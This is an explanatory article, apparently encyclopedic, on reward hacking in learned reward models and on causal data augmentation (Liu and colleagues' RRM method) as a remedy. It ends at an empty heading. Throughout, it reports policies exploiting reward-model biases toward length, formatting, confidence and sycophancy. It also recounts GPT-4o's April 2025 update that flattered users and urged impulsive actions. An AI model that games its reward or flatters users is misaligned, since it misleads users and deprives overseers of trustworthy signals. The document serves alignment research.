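# Causal data augmentation against reward hacking in learned reward models

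## What is a reward model, and how can a policy exploit it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers of large language models use reward models late in training, when a language model can already write fluently but must still learn to write what people want. No formula captures that kind of quality, so developers collect judgements of sample answers, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of judgements for the many answers that nobody will read. The policy is the language model trained against those scores, or the procedure that picks among its answers.

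A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, and a policy trained to score well tends to exploit its errors. The policy can then gain reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Causal data augmentation is one family of remedies, in which researchers identify the features that make an answer good and add training examples meant to stop the reward model from rewarding other features.

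### From preference pairs to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect preference data. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then sample two answers from it to the same prompt. A labeller (a person, or sometimes another model) picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make one preference pair.

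A pair records a choice and no marks, so getting scores out of pairs takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for ranking since 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of the labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

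Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, that means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", giving 1.2 to the chosen answer, about the scattering of sunlight, and 0.4 to the rejected one, about reflections from the sea. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. A training step widens the gap, and the gradient driving this change is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the rejected answer, here 0.31. Once the gap reaches 2, the loss is down to 0.13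 and the pair has little further effect on training. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The loss does not include the labeller's reasons for preferring an answer. Any feature that helps widen the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers will lower the loss. Length or flattering agreement with the user (sycophancy) will do this if the chosen answers in the data happen to have more of it.

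The model in this example scores one answer at a time; it is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs which answer is better. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built theirs from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with nine billion parameters, in *RRM*, a Google DeepMind paper on causal augmentation. The model replies "A" or "B", and they take the probability of "A" as the probability that the first answer is better. They also randomly flip the order of the answers in training, because the model might otherwise learn to favour one position. A pairwise model can represent preferences that no set of scores could reproduce, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But it can't score a lone answer, so ranking many answers takes many comparisons.

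### Three ways to use the reward

Best-of-N selection samples N answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. This procedure counts as a policy because its answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary samples, and a larger N moves that distribution further from the original. Researchers measure the difference as a KL divergence. This is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original model. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

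For best-of-N, many papers computed the drift as

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 1.20 nats at N = 8 and about 3.17 nats at N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and in general not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely. However large N gets, selection can do no more than return the better answer every time, a drift of log 2 or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula comes close when the same text is unlikely to turn up twice among the N samples, which is often a fair assumption for long answers.

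Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The policy $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards the high scorers. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty on drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

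The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times more likely relative to other answers, even if that point is an error in the reward model.

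Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from that last result and runs it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, Rafailov and colleagues reasoned, then one can write the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry gap. Substituting the rest into the loss gives

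$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

and one can train the policy on preference pairs directly. Each update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, hardest where the policy has the order most wrong.

In its original form, DPO has no separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues used one to label the training data. They sampled five answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, compared all ten pairs with their reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst answers. When the reward model ranks answers wrongly, the policy trains on wrong labels.

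### When the score rises and the quality falls

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, defines reward hacking as optimization driving the policy towards answers with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. This can happen even if true utility only stops improving. When true utility falls as predicted reward rises, the problem is usually called overoptimization.

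Measuring this requires some access to true quality, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-N and by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

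The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, peaked, and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-N follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are constants fitted to the data. The peak sits at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. (Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.) They had settled on the formula using N up to 1,000 and then tested it at N up to 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. A KL penalty did not: it halted the policy earlier along the same curve, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

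Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data but stop being better at lengths beyond it. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, hard selection would partly favour noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

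The gold judge was itself a model, with the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment leaves out human labelling errors. It does isolate the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the set-up with newer models and a newer algorithm, Dr.GRPO, and still found this gap. On a summarization task, the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. By then the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers was approaching 50%, which is chance level. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the gold model was used to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers with human-written ones. The policy won 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% after it.

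The harm is not universal. In the same study, a policy with 3 billion parameters rose from 35.6% to 89.9% on summarization under the same algorithm. These models are small, and the effect sizes may not carry over to large ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO-type training also overoptimizes, following much the same curve when GPT-4's verdicts are the reference. Collecting new preference data helps more than switching to DPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model over four rounds, each time adding preferences on the latest policy's answers. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. It stayed positive when they retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each round, but some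 overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design they tried.

Collecting more ordinary comparison pairs seems to bring only slow gains. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192. That reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fits badly. They also derive the same rate as an upper bound, assuming that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing beforehand about the answers' rewards. The bound may not hold for pairs in which one answer is deliberately made worse, because whoever builds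 them does know something about the rewards.

### A causal vocabulary

Gao and colleagues also describe a causal version of the problem. Answer length may correlate with quality because both have a common cause, such as how informative the answer is. A proxy that learns to reward length will then select longer answers that are no better. Four terms from causal inference make this precise, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

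Suppose we have 100 answers to factual questions, and the quality of an answer depends only on its accuracy. Writers who know the subject tend to get the facts right and also to write long answers.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (good) | 40 | 10 |
| Inaccurate (bad) | 10 | 40 |

A *causal graph* has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, arrows run from the writer's knowledge to accuracy and to length, and from accuracy to quality. No arrow runs from length to quality, but 80% of the long answers are good, compared with only 20% of the short ones. A reward model that counted words would therefore predict quality fairly well on this data.

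Two quantities are *conditionally independent* if, once a third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. Here, the answers are good exactly when they are accurate, whatever their length, so quality is independent of length given accuracy, even though quality and length correlate strongly overall.

An *intervention* sets a quantity from outside without changing its usual causes. In a set of 100 answers, say that 50 are good overall, including 40 of the 50 long ones. Learning that an answer is long then raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 80%. But if we pad the 50 short answers with harmless filler, all 100 are long and still only 50 are good. A policy optimized against a reward model that favors length makes its answers longer, so a cue that predicts quality well can fail as a target.

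The *counterfactual* of a particular answer is the text that would have been written if the answer's accuracy had been different but everything else that shaped it, including the writer's style and mood, had stayed the same. Changing the accuracy may still change other features. For example, correcting an error can take an extra sentence, so the counterfactual answer may also be longer.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide an answer's features into causal attributes, such as accuracy, which determine its quality for the given prompt, and spurious attributes, such as length in the example, which only correlate with preference in the data. They assume that true reward is independent of the spurious attributes given the prompt and the causal ones. This assumption is about quality, not labels. If labellers simply like long answers, length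 does cause their choices, and the causal graph for labels needs an arrow from length that the graph for quality lacks. Because nobody can observe a true counterfactual answer, Srivastava and colleagues have a language model approximate one by changing one causal attribute and as little else as possible.

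## Why do reward models learn the wrong cues from preference data?

Reward models learn the wrong cues partly because of their training data, in which chosen answers tend to be longer. Liu and colleagues trained on about 700,000 preference pairs from a public mixture of eight datasets, labeled partly by people and partly by language models. The chosen answer is longer in about 60% of those pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers in the same mixture average 167 words and rejected ones 140. Chosen answers are also longer in other collections. In about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the averages are 192 and 160 words.

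A reward model that only compared lengths would therefore agree with about 60% of the labels in the mixture. Length is a weak cue, since even the best use of it lowers the average loss only from 0.693 (a coin flip) to 0.673. So the imbalance alone doesn't explain why length would strongly influence the scores.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that preference labels come without reasons. Let $S$ be how much better the first answer serves the prompt than the second, and let $A$ be the difference between the answers in features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The labels may depend on $S$ alone or on both $S$ and $A$. Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish these two hypotheses.

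The proof uses a special case. Leaving out a noise term, suppose that the first answer wins with probability

$$\sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

and that $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, so that $A = kS + c$ for some positive $k$. If the labels really ignore $A$, then $\beta_a = 0$. But the expression inside the brackets can be rewritten:

$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - c)$$

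The left side gives the spurious attribute no weight and the right side gives it a weight of 1, but the two sides are equal for every pair in the data. More data of this kind will not distinguish between them.

For example, if the quality gap $S$ between two answers always equals their length gap $A$, the formulas $2S$, $S + A$ and $2A$ fit the labels equally well. Their predictions differ only for pairs that the data never contain, such as one where the better answer is shorter. If $S = 1$ and $A = -1$, they give the better answer winning probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

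Length and quality are not perfectly correlated in real data. The shorter answer wins in a large minority of pairs in the 700,000-pair mixture, so length alone can't explain those labels. A regression on enough pairs could separate the weights of length and quality if each answer came with a measurement of its true quality, but no such measurement exists. The reward model has to infer quality from the text, which is much harder than detecting length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, so a spurious attribute can look just like a relevant one.

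### What selection does with a worthless cue

Suppose a reward model has learned to score answers as quality plus 0.5 times length, where quality and length are independent standard normal variables, so longer answers are no better on average. Best-of-N sampling then keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers.

The score has variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, so its standard deviation is 1.118. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.80. Each point of score comes, on average, with $1/1.25 = 0.8$ points of quality and $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$ points of length. The winner is therefore on average about 1.12 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and its quality averages 2.24. Selecting on quality alone would have given an average of 2.51, so the worthless length cue lowers the winner's quality by about 0.26.

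On random pairs, this reward model would still pick the better answer 85% of the time, which looks good. Raising N to 1,000 increases the extra length to 1.45 and the loss of quality to 0.34. Length acts here like independent random error, so quality keeps rising with N. The toy example therefore shows waste and distortion, but not the collapse in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

The calculation relies on normal distributions, but a more general result does not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that best-of-N changes the average of any feature $g$ by exactly

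$$N \cdot \text{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than the answer in question. With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight $U^{99}$ of 0.37, and one at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 0.00003. What matters under strong selection is which features the very highest scorers share, and a correlation across all answers can miss this.

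### From a weak cue in the data to a strong one in the scores

The classic measurements of length bias come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), which trained reward models and PPO policies from Llama-7B on three datasets.

| | WebGPT (human labels) | Stack (upvotes) | RLCD (synthetic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
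| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last row, they sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (word fragments) and counted only the reward gained within a band. On WebGPT, almost no gain remained, because nearly all of the extra reward came from the average answer growing from 100 to 230 tokens.

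WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and reward score. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between chosen and rejected scores for each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When the model did become confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including when it was wrong. It seems to have learned the length rule from a few easy pairs and almost nothing from the rest, which may explain the strong correlation. Balancing the length differences did not reliably help, and in RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 afterwards.

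### Formatting, agreement and confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested formatting more directly by taking answers that contained a given pattern, such as bold type or a list, and removing only that pattern. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the 700,000-pair mixture, scored the formatted version higher in 95.5% of pairs for bold type and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis. GPT-4 Turbo, which is often used to judge other models, chose the formatted version more often for all six patterns tested, at rates from 76% to 90%.

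Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type from a training set, then added pairs in which only the chosen answer had bold type. The resulting reward model preferred bold type 57.5% of the time with no added pairs and 88% of the time when they made up 0.7% of the data. The size of this effect is less surprising given that no other pair in the data contained bold type and could contradict the added ones.

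In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a small set of interpretable features, on the differences between paired answers. Then they estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. On LMArena (formerly LMSYS Arena), headings, lists and bold type raise that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, another preference dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowers it by 34 points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could easily penalize answers that emphasize sustainability even when the topic matters to the prompt.

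They also found that preferences differ between datasets. Reddit users reward jokes and informality, which the labellers of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mark down. The 700,000-pair mixture draws on both sources. These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that the features cause people's choices, but a reward model can learn a feature even if it doesn't.

Whether a reward model learns sycophancy depends on the pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues showed that, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the labellers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are above zero. Strong preferences count heavily in this average. Suppose labellers choose agreement with probability 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten and 0.01 in the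 tenth. They then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will slightly favour correction on average.

Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because they find them more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this.

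One study measured how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. For factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The model was told which kind of answer to write, so the split might differ for answers written without that instruction. Still, the split predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. As N grew, the policy became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

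Reward models also favour answers that express confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They made two copies of each answer and appended a confidence score of 7–10 to one and 0–3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when RewardBench marks the answer as the worse of its pair. The preference data may encourage this. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowers an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points.

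### Biases that remain in stronger reward models

Newer reward models do better, but not on everything. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and an older one built on the small language model DeBERTa.

One test on school maths problems compared wrong answers (184 words on average) with correct answers that were either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answers were concise but much better when they were padded, which shows a clear preference for length. Several newer models had the opposite problem and did worse when the correct answers were padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

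When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, all five reward models became less accurate at picking it over a wrong one, with an average drop of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy using only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Even the top model on RewardBench 2 did so 31% of the time.

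Two further biases had received little attention in reward models. An option's position in a list shifted preferences by 2% to 28%. Rewards also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical an answer's wording was of particular language models. A simple correction to the models' internal activations reduced the length, hedging and position biases, but it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. Most of these tests use questions with checkable answers, and the biases could differ in size in open-ended writing.

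### Is length a spurious attribute?

The newer models penalise long answers. Fein and colleagues accept some preference about length, since a reader can reasonably prefer a correct maths answer of 171 words to one of 477, but they hold that length should not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

Extra words sometimes add information. An answer about why the sky is blue improves if a new sentence explains why it isn't violet, but not if a new sentence of the same length repeats the first one. So "make the answer longer" isn't a single intervention, because its effect on quality depends on which words are added.

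Lamparth and colleagues define spurious attributes much as Srivastava and colleagues do, but relative to a chosen list of attributes. Length, for example, may count as spurious only if the list includes how informative an answer is. They acknowledge that their definition may class length as relevant, because natural features like length work through several mechanisms at once. In that case, removing length from the reward entirely would remove some useful signal along with the bias.

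A result from Singhal and colleagues suggests that training for length can improve answers. They ran PPO with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. These annotators may have favored length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight ordinary samples gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens against the length-trained policy's 118, yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer.

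### A deployed case: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of why a GPT‑4o update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,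 OpenAI had written that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI did not say that its primary reward signal had learned sycophancy, and it gave no measurements that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the experiments do, namely that a company can add a biased approval signal to a working mix of rewards and release the resulting model.

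OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the results of its other evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward.

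## How does mixing answers from different prompts remove spurious cues?

In ordinary preference data, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore predict many labels by comparing the two answers with each other and making little use of the prompt. There is some evidence that reward models do this. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question generally changed a reward model's score less than deleting parts of the worked solution did. (A worked solution often gives away the question, so this shows less than it might seem to.)

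Liu and colleagues presented the robust reward model (RRM) method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. The method adds training pairs in which one or both answers come from a different prompt. The answers in these pairs still differ in length and formatting, but those differences no longer predict the label. All the answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write new ones.

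### A graph with one disputed arrow

The method starts from a causal graph with six quantities: the prompt $X$, the answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the preference label $C$, and the two differences $S$ and $A$ from Proposition 3.1. $S$ is how much better the first answer serves the prompt than the second, so arrows run to it from the prompt and both answers. $A$ is the difference in spurious attributes, which the paper calls artifacts, and arrows run to it only from the answers. An arrow also runs from $S$ to the label. Whether one runs from $A$ to the label is disputed, and Liu and colleagues want a reward model that behaves as if there were none.

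A feature belongs to $A$ if a reader can judge it without seeing the prompt. For example, an answer's word count belongs to $A$, but whether the answer is too long for its prompt belongs to $S$.

Liu and colleagues assume that $S$ and $A$ together capture everything that affects the label. If no arrow runs from $A$ to $C$, two conditional independences follow from the graph:

$$A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \perp C \mid S$$

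The relation on the left means that the artifact gives no further information about the label once both texts are known. This suggests keeping two answers and changing the prompt, which can change the label but not the artifact. The relation on the right means that the artifact does not predict the label among pairs with the same $S$. This suggests keeping an on-topic answer as the winner and changing the off-topic loser, which changes the artifact but not the label.

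### Fifteen pairs for one prompt

To build the new pairs, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which lines up every example with two others at random. That gives three prompts and six answers, as in this invented case:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | Six minutes for a soft yolk, or ten for a firm one. (12 words) | Until it is done. (4 words) |
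| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which became the seat of government in 1927. (9 words) | Sydney. (1 word) |
| Name a word that rhymes with "cat". | Try "hat". (2 words) | That is a great question, and there are so many lovely words to choose from in English! (17 words) |

Six answers make fifteen possible pairs. With the egg prompt attached, they get these labels:

- One pair sets the two egg answers against each other. This is the original pair, and it keeps its original label.
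- Eight pairs set one of the two egg answers against one of the four other answers. The egg answer wins.
- Six pairs set two of the four other answers against each other. These are tie pairs.

Each original pair yields fourteen new ones. The pairs for the Australia and "cat" prompts also yield fourteen each, using other random partners.

The labels depend only on which prompt each answer was written for. For the prompt about boiling an egg, "Until it is done" is labeled better than the accurate sentence about Canberra, because Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt. "Canberra" and "Sydney" tie because neither answers the egg question. A label would be wrong if a random answer happened to suit the prompt, but that should be rare in a mixture of 700,000 pairs.

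Liu and colleagues' pairwise model outputs a probability, so a tie has a target of 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model needs some adaptation, so when Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced RRM with one in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, they penalised the squared gap between the scores of tied answers. For a small gap $\Delta$, cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 is approximately $\log 2 + \Delta^2/8$, so it would have nearly the same effect.

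### Why the cues balance out

In the eight pairs that compare an egg answer with another answer, the longer answer wins five times and the shorter three. But the 12-word egg answer beats the 17-word reply about lovely words under the egg prompt and loses to it under the "cat" prompt. If each of the three prompts used the other two as partners, any two answers from different prompts would be compared twice, and each would win once. The longer answer would therefore win exactly 12 of the 24 pairs.

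In the real dataset the partners are random, so exact mirror images are rare, but the symmetry still holds on average. The winner and loser are random answers to two different random prompts, so winners and losers have the same distribution of lengths, bold type, emojis, stock phrases and any other feature that depends only on the answer. The method's main advantage over a correction aimed at length is that nobody has to list or measure these features.

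The original pairs remain in the training set, and the longer answer wins about 60% of them. With eight balanced pairs for each original one, the longer answer would win about 51% of all pairs that have a winner.

Liu and colleagues don't train on all of the new pairs, because most would be too easy. They first train an ordinary reward model and run it on a random half of the new pairs. They keep a pair only if the model's probability misses the target by at least 0.2. If an on-topic answer should beat an off-topic one, they keep the pair when the model gave the on-topic answer a probability of 0.8 or less, and if the two answers should tie, they keep it when the model gave either one 0.7 or more.

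The final set has 2.4 million examples, of which 700,000 are the originals and 1.7 million are new. Fourteen new pairs for each original would make 9.8 million. Half of those, 4.9 million, were checked, and roughly 35% of them were kept. This means an ordinary reward model was substantially wrong on about a third of the comparisons checked. Many of these were presumably ties in which it still scored one answer clearly higher.

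The filter also disturbs the symmetry. A reward model that favours long answers will make more mistakes when the off-topic answer is the longer one, so the pairs the filter keeps should more often have shorter winners. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that longer and shorter winners are closer to equal in number in the final set than in the original data. Chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in the original data, but are shorter in the final set.

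### Qualities that do not depend on the prompt

The balancing also applies to features that developers want a reward model to keep, such as truth, as the tie between "Canberra" and "Sydney" illustrates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for safety. A tie between a safe and an unsafe off-topic answer could teach the model to ignore the danger. In four of the eight pairs with an on-topic winner, the winner is an answer the labeller originally rejected, possibly because it was unsafe. Liu and colleagues propose filtering out unsafe winners with a separate safety model, or having an AI judge check the new labels against explicit rules on safety, style and factual accuracy, but leave both to future work.

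The effect on safety seems to depend on the set-up. On RewardBench's safety questions, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' main experiment but fell by about 9 in Lu and colleagues' reproduction with a model of the same size. The reproduction used a tenth of the data, a Bradley–Terry model and a different loss for ties, so it is hard to tell which change caused the difference.

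### Does the artifact stop affecting the label?

Proposition 3.2 in the RRM paper makes a stronger claim than balance, stating that if a reward model trains on both the original and the new pairs, the graph has no arrow from $A$ to $C$. The proof is that an arrow would break the two independence relations, which the new pairs satisfy by construction.

This argument is about how the labels relate to artifacts, and a trained model's scores may not relate to artifacts in the same way. It also covers only the labels that Liu and colleagues assigned by rule. If some labellers chose answers for their length, those choices are still in the data, and the new pairs dilute their influence without removing it.

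The relation $A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2)$ is also no help with a feature like length. Anyone who has both texts can count the words, so the count adds no information even if length strongly affects the label. The relation holds with the disputed arrow and without it. The proof rules this case out by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences that the graph implies. A feature that the texts fully determine violates that assumption. (The proof of Proposition 3.1 gives $A$ a random component, but a word count has none.)

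The remaining condition, $A \perp C \mid S$, must hold at every value of $S$, but the new pairs test it only at the extremes. $S$ is about zero in tie pairs, where neither answer addresses the prompt, and very large when an on-topic answer is paired with an off-topic one. In the training set, only the original pairs cover the values in between, where both answers are on-topic but differ somewhat in quality.

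Whether this gap matters depends on which functions the reward model can learn. If its log-odds must have the form $\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha$, as in the proof of Proposition 3.1, the tie pairs are enough. When $S = 0$, the probability must be 0.5 for every value of $A$, so $\beta_a$ and $\alpha$ must both be zero. In the earlier example, $2S$, $S + A$ and $2A$ fitted the labels equally well because quality and length always moved together. For an off-topic pair with $S = 0$ and $A = 1$, they give probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, so only $2S$ fits a tie.

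A neural network doesn't have to use the same weight for length everywhere. Consider this rule:

- Score an off-topic answer 0.
- Score an on-topic answer 10, plus 0.1 for every word.

The rule gives every tie pair a probability of exactly 0.5 and prefers every on-topic answer to every off-topic one with a probability above 0.9999. It therefore fits all fourteen new pairs almost perfectly, and no amount of further mixing would expose that it compares only word counts when both answers are on-topic. It prefers the better egg answer, with a probability of 0.69, because that answer is eight words longer. If twenty words of filler were added to that answer, the rule would prefer the padded version to the original with a probability of 0.88.

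In this conditional shortcut, the reward model ignores length among off-topic answers and rewards it among on-topic ones. The original pairs penalize this shortcut whenever the shorter answer is preferred, but they did so before the augmentation too. Comparisons between on-topic answers matter most in use, because best-of-N selection and policy training mainly compare answers that a model wrote for the same prompt.

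Srivastava and colleagues, whose method also attaches answers to unrelated prompts, describe the resulting ties in terms that fit this objection. They say the ties train the reward model to disregard spurious differences "when causal relevance is absent", but causal relevance is present when both answers are on topic.

If the indifference a reward model learns from tie pairs carries over only partly to on-topic answers, the model may keep more of its preference for safe and true answers. Full transfer would weaken the preference for true answers along with the preference for long ones, since the tie pairs treat both features alike. Only the original labels can teach the model to keep preferring true answers while ignoring length.

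### Do trained reward models take the shortcut?

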